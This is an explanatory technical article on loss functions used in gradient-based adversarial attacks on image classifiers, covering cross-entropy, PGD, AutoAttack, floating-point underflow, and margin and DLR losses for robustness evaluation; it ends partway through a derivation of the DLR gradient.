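# Loss functions for adversarial attacks beyond cross-entropy

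## How a gradient attack works and what its loss is for

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers mostly use such attacks to measure robustness, by attacking every image in a test set and counting those the model still classifies correctly. Most attacks use a gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect some function of the model's output, called the attack loss. They then adjust all the pixels accordingly. The usual attack loss is cross-entropy, which most developers also use to train classifiers, but it sometimes fails, so researchers have developed alternatives.

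### From an image to a loss value

A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs that much of this literature uses, images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x holds 3,072 numbers. The classifier returns one raw score, called a logit, for each of the K classes (ten in CIFAR-10). The logits are written z_1 to z_K, and the model's decision is the class with the largest logit.

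The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The exponentials make every term positive and the division makes the terms add up to one. Cross-entropy is then minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class y:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

If a model gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy is about 0.41 if the true class has logit 2, and about 1.41 if it has logit 1, in which case the model is wrong.

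Training adjusts the model's weights to make cross-entropy small on average, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input x to make the loss large. The same software computes both gradients, so an attack takes little more work to write than a training loop.

### The allowed changes and the attacker

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. Every evaluation therefore fixes a set S of allowed changes, small enough that the true class should stay the same. The most common choice is the l-infinity ball of radius ε, which lets each value in the image change by at most ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so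 this amounts to eight brightness levels.

The l2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the leaderboard's radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker may therefore shift one value by half its full range if all the others stay the same. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the l-infinity ball allows, produces a change of length 1.74, far outside the l2 ball.

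Neither ball realistically describes what attackers do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this but defends the convention because it is precise and because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

An adversarial example is a point x' in S that the model classifies as something other than y. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class t. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, and can compute exact gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Evaluations mostly assume the white-box setting, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

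### Why the attack needs a substitute

The attacker wants the model to err, but a gradient method can't optimize that goal directly. As a function of the image, the goal is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. A small change to a pixel nearly always leaves the model's answer the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. At the boundary between right and wrong answers, the function jumps and has no derivative.

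The attack therefore tries to maximise a differentiable substitute, called a surrogate loss. The same difficulty arises in training, where minimising the number of errors directly is a combinatorial problem, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) explains. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack using both the surrogate and the yes-or-no function. The surrogate supplies the gradient, and the yes-or-no function is used after each step to check whether the model now errs. If it does, the search can stop.

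Cross-entropy and classification error need not agree. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer, because the true class has more than half of the probability. A value above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because the true class has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between these values, the model may be right or wrong. If the true class has probability 0.4 and another class has 0.5, the model is wrong with a cross-entropy of 0.92. If the true class has 0.2 and the other nine share the rest equally, the model is right even though its cross-entropy is higher, at 1.61. An attack can therefore raise its loss substantially without getting any closer to an error.

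### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the l-infinity ball, one step is

x_(k+1) = Proj_S( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

Here L is the attack loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image: 3,072 derivatives, one for each value. The sign function replaces every derivative by +1, −1 or 0, so that a gradient of (0.3, −0.0002, 0) becomes (+1, −1, 0). The step size α says how far each value then moves. Proj_S, the projection, returns the nearest point in the allowed set. (Since the attack makes the loss larger, "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.)

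For the l-infinity ball, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original. When ε is 8/255, a value that starts at 0.500 can range from about 0.469 to 0.531. If α is 2/255 and the derivative stays positive, the value reaches the upper limit after four steps, and the projection returns it to that limit if a fifth step pushes it past. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 1. For the l2 ball, the projection scales any change longer than ε down to length ε.

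The sign comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If the loss is linear near x, with gradient g, a change η raises it by the sum of the products g_i · η_i. When no η_i may exceed ε in size, the loss rises most if every value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. With thousands of values, tiny changes add up to a large effect on the output. Goodfellow and colleagues took this step once, at full size, and named it the fast gradient sign method.

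Real networks are only roughly linear, so an attack works better when it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in S and, on CIFAR-10, take 7 or 20 steps of two brightness levels each. They still use only the gradient's sign because that makes the step size easier to choose. More recent evaluations run longer. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use 100 steps.

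An untargeted cross-entropy attack can be made targeted just by changing the class used in the loss and reversing the direction of the step. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the untargeted step adds the sign of the gradient of the loss for the true class y, while the targeted step subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the target class t. Subtracting lowers the loss for t, which makes t more probable.

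The loss surface has many local peaks, and a single run may end on one where the model still classifies the input correctly. Attackers therefore repeat the search from several random starting points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. If each random start works with probability 0.1, at least one of twenty independent starts works with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88.

### What the sign step discards

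Multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change the signs of its entries. Attacks in the l2 ball commonly divide the gradient by its length, which also cancels the multiplier. In exact arithmetic, the step therefore depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length.

Because PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, multiplying the gradient by a positive number does not change its steps. If a function h has a positive slope, the gradient of h(L) is the gradient of L times a positive number. A positive loss and its square therefore send PGD along the same path from the same start. To improve on an existing loss, a new one must change the direction of the gradient or exploit the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A derivative too small for the machine to store becomes zero, so its sign is also zero and the pixel does not change.

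The argument holds for the plain sign step and for full normalisation, but not for every optimiser. Gowal and colleagues treat the sign as one option among several and usually start with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Longer gradients count for more in these averages, so changes in gradient length between steps affect the path.

Some attack losses also alter the gradient deliberately with a stop-gradient (or "detach"), an instruction to use a quantity's value but treat it as a constant when differentiating. It leaves the value of the loss as it was and changes only the gradient:

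u · stop(u) has the value u², but its derivative with respect to u is u instead of 2u.

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change in S. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly for these balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large models. Researchers instead report the share of images that the model classifies correctly both before and after a particular attack.

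The reported robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. Running the model on the altered image confirms a successful attack, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one. If 60 of 100 test images have an adversarial example within S and an attack finds one for only 45 of them, the reported robust accuracy is 55%, but the true value is 40%.

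Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's obscurity to that attack. They contrast this with ordinary test error, which a held-out sample estimates correctly on average. Testing more images does not reduce obscurity, because the attack can only underestimate the risk. Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change to a given image can succeed, but this bound is often much too low.

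A poor attack loss therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Because an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, the loss that yields the lower value on the same model, images and allowed set gives the better estimate. Combining attacks can improve the estimate further. If another attack breaks 45 images in the example above, some of which the first attack missed, and the two together break 52, the upper bound on robust accuracy drops to 48%.

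### APGD and AutoAttack

Plain PGD uses the gradient of the loss but not its value. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) objected that PGD's step size stays the same regardless of how many steps remain or whether the search is making progress. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) sets the step size based on the loss values observed during the search.

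APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move any pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. It reviews progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After halving, APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far and searches more finely around it. It also uses momentum, combining three quarters of each new step with one quarter of the previous move.

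APGD uses the gradient of the loss to set the direction of each step, and the value of the loss to decide when to shrink the step and where to resume the search. These decisions depend on comparing loss values at different points, and replacing the loss with an increasing function of it doesn't change those comparisons. Rescaling the loss by a different amount at each point may change them, even if the gradient points the same way everywhere.

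Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed package that needs no tuning:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, in a single run.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which is a ratio of differences between logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
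- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, with 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, it targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Each white-box run has 100 steps. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, guards against gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. Carlini and colleagues recommend gradient-free attacks as a check for gradient masking because these attacks should almost always do worse than white-box attacks. If they do better, something is wrong with the gradients.

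Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It has since become a common standard, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench, which relies on it, as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Xie and colleagues complain that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train, and they look for a single attack with a better loss that could achieve most of the same results.

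## Why cross-entropy can mislead an attack

An attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong class a higher probability than the true class, but cross-entropy measures only how little probability the true class gets. Raising cross-entropy usually helps an attack, but the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, or it can point towards several wrong classes at once, so that the attack reaches none of them. Even a search that finds the point with the highest loss can fail, because the model may classify that point correctly.

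### The gradient as a sum over wrong classes

Cross-entropy is −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)). The first term contributes −∇z_y to the gradient. In the second term, the derivative with respect to each logit z_i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability p_i. Croce and Hein collect the terms as

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇z_i

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the true-class term splits into one piece for each wrong class:

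∇CE = Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each term is the direction in which wrong class i gains on the true class y, weighted by the probability of class i. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the same form for targeted attacks, with the target class in place of y.

Dividing the weights by their total separates the gradient's length from its direction:

∇CE = (1 − p_y) · Σ_(i≠y) w_i ∇(z_i − z_y), where w_i = p_i / (1 − p_y)

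The weights w_i add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average over the wrong classes. They depend only on the wrong-class logits, because the true-class logit cancels when p_i is divided by 1 − p_y. If the true class has logit 2 and the wrong classes have logits 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the factor 1 − p_y is about 0.33. Raising the true-class logit to 20 leaves the weights unchanged but shrinks the factor to about 8 × 10⁻⁹. In exact arithmetic, PGD would take the same step in both cases, since it uses only the sign of each derivative.

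### Gradients too small to store

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent of limited range. Half precision uses 16 bits for each number, single precision 32 and double precision 64. A positive number too small to represent becomes zero, which is called underflow. Rounding also discards a small number added to a much larger one.

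In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu trace the failure of some cross-entropy attacks to underflow. They subtract the largest logit from all the logits before taking exponentials, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The largest exponential is then 1 and the second largest is e^(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits. By their calculation, e^(−Δ) underflows when the gap reaches about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. At these gaps, e^(−Δ) equals the smallest positive number in each format, which is 2^(−24), 2^(−149) and 2^(−1074) respectively.

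If the model is right and the gap exceeds the threshold, every wrong-class probability is zero, and so is the whole gradient. PGD then leaves the image where it started, so the measured robust accuracy equals the accuracy on unaltered images, however fragile the model is.

Yu and Xu give the same thresholds for the point at which the computed p_y equals 1, but p_y gets there much sooner. With one close rival, p_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Single precision has 24 significant binary digits, so 1 + e^(−Δ) rounds to exactly 1 once e^(−Δ) falls to 2^(−24). That happens at a gap of 24 × ln 2, or about 16.64. (Half precision underflows at the same gap because its smallest positive number happens to be 2^(−24).) The same calculation with 11 and 53 significant digits gives the other two formats:

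| Format | Gap at which p_y rounds to 1 | Gap at which e^(−Δ) underflows |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 7.62 | 16.64 |
| Single precision | 16.64 | 103.28 |
| Double precision | 36.74 | 744.44 |

Between the two gaps, the computed gradient is nonzero but wrong. Automatic differentiation usually computes it in Croce and Hein's form, where the true-class term has the coefficient −(1 − p_y). Once p_y rounds to 1, that coefficient is exactly zero, but the wrong-class coefficients p_i are still positive. The attack then keeps raising the wrong-class logits without accounting for how each step changes the true-class logit.

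Suppose brightening a pixel raises a rival class's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's logit at a rate of 3. The gap between them grows at a rate of 2, so the attack should darken the pixel. Without the true-class term, the computed derivative is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel and widens the gap. Computing the differences ∇(z_i − z_y) before multiplying them by p_i would keep the sign correct until e^(−Δ) itself underflowed.

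The size of the logit gap depends partly on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on a model's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, consider multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a factor α. As α grows, the cross-entropy gradient at every correctly classified point shrinks towards zero. In finite precision, it becomes exactly zero once α is large enough, and PGD gets stuck. Their FAB attack gives the same result for any positive α because it uses gradients of logit differences. Dividing the logits by a constant can restore much of the strength that cross-entropy attacks lose.

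Most models do not need this repair. Yu and Xu plotted the gaps of three defended CIFAR-10 models in single precision. Two had gaps below 10, which are far too small to cause underflow, and the third had gaps in the thousands. PGD with cross-entropy overestimated the robustness of the first two as well. Yu and Xu attribute this to rounding errors, which they believe do the most harm near the boundary between right and wrong answers.

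Their evidence comes from a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training (training on attacked images). They selected images on which cross-entropy failed but their own loss, which divides the logits by the gap, succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed positive. Under their loss, it fell smoothly below zero.

The stall is real, but rounding is a doubtful explanation. Yu and Xu analyse the error in a two-class problem, where the gradient is a positive coefficient times ∇(z_2 − z_1). Unless the coefficient becomes zero, an error in it changes only the gradient's length, which PGD ignores. Their loss divides the logits by the gap, which also changes the class weights w_i, so it may succeed because it gives a better direction. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for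 Adversarial Attacks*, extends the analysis to targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed, and again names underflow and rounding as key causes.

### A direction shared among several classes

The weighted average in the gradient can be a poor direction even in exact arithmetic. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. Their classifier takes two numbers, x_1 and x_2, and returns three logits:

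z_1 = −x_2, z_2 = −x_1, z_3 = x_1

The input (0, −1) has logits 1, 0 and 0, and its true class is class 1. The attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in any direction.

Class 2 gains on class 1 fastest in the direction (−1, 1), and class 3 in the direction (1, 1). The two wrong classes have equal logits, so each direction has a weight of one half. Their horizontal parts cancel, and the average direction is (0, 1). A cross-entropy attack starting from the original input therefore moves straight up to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the model still correctly predicts class 1.

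An attack aimed only at class 3 moves diagonally by (0.57, 0.57), which is also a distance of 0.8. The logits become about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the model predicts class 3. Moving in the mirror-image direction works equally well for class 2. The cross-entropy attack fails only because it aims at both classes at once.

Random restarts help little here. Cross-entropy has no other local maximum in the allowed disc, so gradient ascent from any other starting point leads towards the same correctly classified point. An attack that checks the model's prediction after every step might still find an error if its path crosses a misclassified point.

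The differences between the wrong-class logits determine how evenly the direction is spread across the wrong classes. If all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 have the same logit, each gets a weight of one ninth. If one wrong class has a logit 3 higher than another, its weight is about 20 times as large (e^3), and the second class hardly affects the direction. Scaling the logits by a factor above 1 increases these differences and concentrates the weights, while a factor below 1 makes the weights more even.

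Using many classes can also help an attack, since the wrong class with the highest logit at the start may not be the easiest to reach. Yu and Xu found that attacks on the TRADES model grew stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient. In Robey and colleagues' example, the horizontal parts of the two directions cancel because they are exactly opposite and the two wrong classes have equal logits, and so equal weights. This cancellation need not happen in a trained network.

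### Correct answers with a higher loss than errors

Even with a good search direction, an attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss an error, because the model may be right at the point with the highest loss. Suppose an attacker can reach two points in a three-class problem, and class 1 is the true class. At the first point, the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. It is right, and its cross-entropy is −log 0.34, or 1.08. At the second point, the probabilities are 0.49, 0.51 and 0. The model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so the attack chooses the first point.

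The conflict arises because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, while the decision also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. With two classes, the one wrong class gets all of it. If class 1 is the true class, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(z_2 − z_1)), which increases with z_2 − z_1, so the highest loss is at an error if one exists. The direction problem also disappears with two classes, and only the numerical problem remains.

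Cross-entropy can be higher for a correct prediction than for an error, and the gap can grow with the number of classes. Robey and colleagues compare two predictions over K classes. In the first, the probabilities are nearly uniform and the true class is barely ahead, so the prediction is correct, but the loss approaches log K. In the second, the true class and one rival split all the probability and the rival is barely ahead, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss approaches log 2. With 1,000 classes, these limits are 6.91 and 0.69.

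This pair of points is hypothetical, since Robey and colleagues do not show that an attacker could reach both on a real network, but their two-input classifier does have the problem. The correctly classified point (0, −0.2) has a cross-entropy of 0.97, while the misclassified point reached by the diagonal move has 0.92. More steps, a better step size or more precise arithmetic would only bring the attack closer to the correctly classified point.

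### Maximising an upper bound

Robey and colleagues trace the conflict to the transfer of a loss from training to attack. In training, cross-entropy stands in for the classification error (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). The substitution is sound because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so pushing the bound down also limits the error. (With natural logarithms, cross-entropy must first be divided by log 2. The error in the three-class example counts as 1, but its loss is only 0.71.)

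An attacker who maximises cross-entropy raises an upper bound on the classification error. A higher upper bound allows the error to be 1 but doesn't force it to be, so cross-entropy can be very large at its maximum while the model is still right. Robey and colleagues conclude that an attacker should maximise the error itself or a lower bound on it, while the defender minimises the upper bound. The attacker and the defender then optimise different functions, hence the "non-zero-sum game" in their title.

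An attacker can instead maximise z_j − z_y over every allowed change and every wrong class j, where z_j and z_y are the logits of class j and the true class y. If the largest difference is positive, the model prefers class j to the true class and the attack has found an adversarial example. If it is negative, no allowed change produces one. Finding the exact maximum would therefore show whether the model is robust at that image, whereas maximising cross-entropy would not.

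The proof follows almost directly from the rule that the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Croce and Hein had already noted that the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit has a positive global maximum if an adversarial example exists. The result also assumes that the attacker finds the global maximum, which is impractical for a large network.

Robey and colleagues turn the idea into an attack called Best Targeted Attack (BETA). It keeps a separate altered image for each wrong class j and repeatedly steps along the gradient of z_j − z_y, projecting back into the allowed set after each step. It then returns the image with the largest z_j − z_y. Each search targets one class, so directions toward different classes cannot cancel, but an attack on a ten-class model needs nine searches.

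On nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it was about five times as fast on average. However, targeted APGD with the same number of steps did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine. Neither BETA nor targeted APGD uses cross-entropy, so the comparison doesn't show how much cross-entropy's misranking weakens an attack.

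In a more direct test, they trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, in seven ways and attacked each version with ten steps of standard PGD and ten steps of BETA. On the checkpoints chosen by early stopping, robust accuracy was always lower under BETA, by 1.1 to 4.3 points. On the final checkpoints, it was lower for five models and slightly higher for two. BETA also used nine times as many gradients as PGD and a different optimiser, so only part of its advantage can come from the loss. The results suggest that cross-entropy's misalignment raises measured robust accuracy by at most a few points on these models, a far smaller effect than the complete attack failure that underflow can cause.

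### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for its chosen class t, whose gradient is the sum of p_i ∇(z_i − z_t) over the other classes. At the start, the model is usually confident in the true class y, so p_y is close to 1 and the gradient is close to ∇(z_y − z_t). This gradient is not scaled down much, and it involves only the true and target classes. It vanishes only when the target class has almost all the probability, by which time the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack on a very confident model, the gradient is instead smallest at the start, before the attack has changed the input.

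Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, divide the path of a targeted attack into three regions:

- The model gives some class other than the target a probability of at least 0.9. The gradient is approximately the difference between that class's logit gradient and the target's.
- No class has a probability of 0.9. The gradient is a weighted sum over all the non-target classes, with weights that add up to less than 1.
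- The target class has a probability of at least 0.9. The gradient approaches zero.

The value of 0.9 is a convention based on observations of attacks on 1,000 images, and nothing changes abruptly there. At exactly 0.9 in the last region, the weights still add up to 0.1, and a sign step is unaffected by the difference between 0.1 and 1. The gradient approaches zero only as the target's probability approaches 1.

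Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy attacks cannot push the target's logit past a certain level, whereas an attack that follows the gradient of the logit itself can. They observed this limit over 250 steps on an ordinary pretrained ImageNet network. Taking the sign of the gradient did not remove the limit. In a two-dimensional toy problem, taking the sign enlarged the area where the attack could still move, but the gradient remained exactly zero in the middle of the target region.

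They put the cut-off at gradient entries of about 10^(−8) in single precision. But single precision can store positive numbers down to about 10^(−45), and even a number that small has a usable sign. A value near 10^(−8) is closer to the point where the target's probability rounds to 1 and the target's term drops out of the gradient.

The same experiments also contain a result in cross-entropy's favour. Ozbulak and colleagues scaled every step so that the total change to the image was the same for each method, then counted the steps needed to make the target class win. The averages were:

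| Source of the step | Average steps to success |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 55 |
| Gradient of the target's logit | 80 |
| Target's logit combined with the runner-up's | 95 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 116 |

Cross-entropy also needed the smallest total change in Euclidean length. This fits the algebra, since a targeted cross-entropy attack starts with a strong gradient that both lowers the leading class and raises the target. The sign step's poor result depends on how the change was measured. When every method used the same multiplier instead, the sign step needed the fewest steps, 80 against 114 for the plain cross-entropy gradient, because it made much larger changes. In the l-infinity ball, only the largest change to any value counts, so changing every pixel counts no more than changing one by the same amount.

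The ceiling on the target's logit has no effect on robust accuracy, because an image counts as broken as soon as the model misclassifies it. The ceiling matters when an adversarial example needs a wide margin, for instance because the attacker intends to use it against a different model. Ozbulak and colleagues expect cross-entropy examples to transfer less well for this reason. In a two-class problem, a target whose logit leads by 5 has a probability of 0.993, and one whose logit leads by 10 has 0.99995, which leaves little gradient to increase the lead further. *Logit Margin Matters* examines whether an attack that keeps increasing the target's lead would transfer better.

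## Losses built on the margin between classes

An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong-class logit exceeds the true-class logit, and margin losses directly measure the distance to that point. The simplest margin loss is the difference between the true-class logit and the largest wrong-class logit. Later versions divide this margin by another difference between logits or replace the logits with probabilities. Both changes alter the direction the attack moves.

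### Seven objectives in one attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested the margin against six other objectives. Their attack differs from PGD in having no fixed limit on the size of the change. It looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a target class t, by minimising

D(x, x') + c · f(x')

Here D is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x', and f is an objective that should be zero or negative exactly when the model classifies x' as t. The constant c sets the weight of f. If c is too small, the image hardly changes, and if c is too large, the attack moves too quickly towards class t and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search over c for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps per round.

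They used 1,000 random instances and measured each change by its Euclidean length. The results in the table below are for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 gave the same ranking. p_max and z_max are the largest probability and logit among the classes other than t, and softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u) is a smooth version of max(u, 0).

| Objective f | Average change, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
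|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| f2: max(p_max − p_t, 0) | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f3: softplus(p_max − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f4: max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f5: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| f6: max(z_max − z_t, 0) | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| f7: softplus(z_max − z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The averages cover successful attacks only, so f2's low average probably reflects easier images. Carlini and Wagner chose f6, the margin between logits. f2 has the same formula but uses probabilities instead of logits, which cut the success rate on random targets from 100% to 44%.

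Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the softmax function. Along a straight line from an original image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. They measured an average gradient of about 2^(−20) near the original image and 2^(−1) at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the end. The average c for f4 was a million.

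PGD doesn't have this problem, because it has no distance term to balance against the loss and its sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

The result for cross-entropy (f1) is harder to interpret. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst objective and report a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, but in their results f1 never failed and needed only 18% to 34% more change than f6. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, also admits that two of the published equations are wrong, without saying which. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive. The printed f1 has the wrong sign for a targeted attack, because minimising it would make the target less likely. With the obvious corrections, f1 and f5 would differ only by a constant and should have performed equally well, so the code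 probably used something else for at least one of them.

If f5 was in fact −log(2p_t), its good result makes sense. The logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, so while the model is confident in the true class y, log p_t is almost equal to z_t − z_y and the objective behaves like a margin between logits.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that, on two small CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image when its objective used the logit margin but could stall when the objective used softmax outputs or cross-entropy.

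The final version of the attack minimises max(z_max − z_t, −κ), where z_t is the target class's logit, z_max is the largest logit among the other classes, and κ sets how far z_t must exceed z_max. With κ = 0, this term becomes constant once z_t reaches z_max, and the distance term then moves the image back towards the original. Carlini now considers the whole attack too complicated and prefers PGD because it is simpler. The margin z_max − z_t also works as a loss in PGD, where it does not need to be clipped at −κ.

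### The margin loss

For an untargeted attack, the margin loss (or CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner) compares the true class y with its strongest rival:

CW = z_max − z_y, where z_max is the largest logit among the wrong classes

The loss is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the true class, and zero when the true class ties with the highest-scoring wrong class. Its sign therefore always separates successful attacks from failed ones, which no single cross-entropy threshold can do when there are more than two classes.

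The gradient is

∇CW = ∇z_max − ∇z_y

The coefficients are 1 and −1 however confident the model is. There are no exponentials to underflow and no probabilities to round to 1.

A margin loss uses the difference between two logits, so shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't change it. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes, 2024) lists attack objectives that use only one of the two, either lowering the largest logit or raising the second largest. A step that lowers every logit by 5 improves the first of these objectives by 5 without changing the decision.

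The margin loss is not differentiable where two wrong classes tie for the highest score. This happens at the starting point of Robey and colleagues' two-input classifier, where the cross-entropy attack moves straight up between two wrong classes and reaches neither. If the software breaks the tie by picking one class, the margin attack moves diagonally towards that class and succeeds. If it splits the gradient evenly between the two classes, the margin attack fails just as the cross-entropy attack does.

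### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein objected that the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, although the decision does not. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by a second difference:

DLR = −(z_y − z_max) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 is the largest logit, z_π2 the second largest and z_π3 the third largest, counting all classes.

Shifting and rescaling the logits don't change the ratio. If every logit z_i becomes c·z_i + s, with c positive, the order of the classes stays the same. The shift s cancels in each difference, so the numerator becomes c(z_y − z_max) and the denominator becomes c(z_π1 − z_π3). The factor c then cancels in the ratio.

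The proof still works if c and s vary from image to image, and here DLR has a real advantage over the margin. Write m for the margin loss. If a model multiplies its logits by a factor c that depends on the image, the gradient of the margin becomes

∇(c·m) = c∇m + m∇c

While the model classifies the image correctly, m is negative, so the second term favors shrinking c. For example, dividing all the logits by ten could raise the margin from −10 to −1 without changing the true class's lead relative to the other logit differences. DLR would stay the same. If c is the same for every image, ∇c is zero and its value doesn't affect a sign step on the margin. In that case, Croce and Hein's warning that extreme rescaling could mask the margin's gradients matters only at the limits of numerical precision.

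DLR uses the third-largest logit in its denominator to keep the loss from being constant at correctly classified points. At these points, the true class has the largest logit and the strongest other class has the second largest, so dividing by z_π1 − z_π2 would always give −1 and the attack would have no gradient to follow. With the third logit, the loss ranges from −1, when the second and third classes tie, to 0, when the first and second tie. Because it needs a third logit, DLR is undefined for a model with only two classes.

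The third logit also affects the direction of the attack. Let λ = (z_y − z_π2) / (z_y − z_π3), which lies between 0 and 1 while the model is right. Differentiating the ratio gives

∇DLR = [∇z_π2 − (1 − λ)∇z_y − λ∇z_π3] / (z_y − z_π3)

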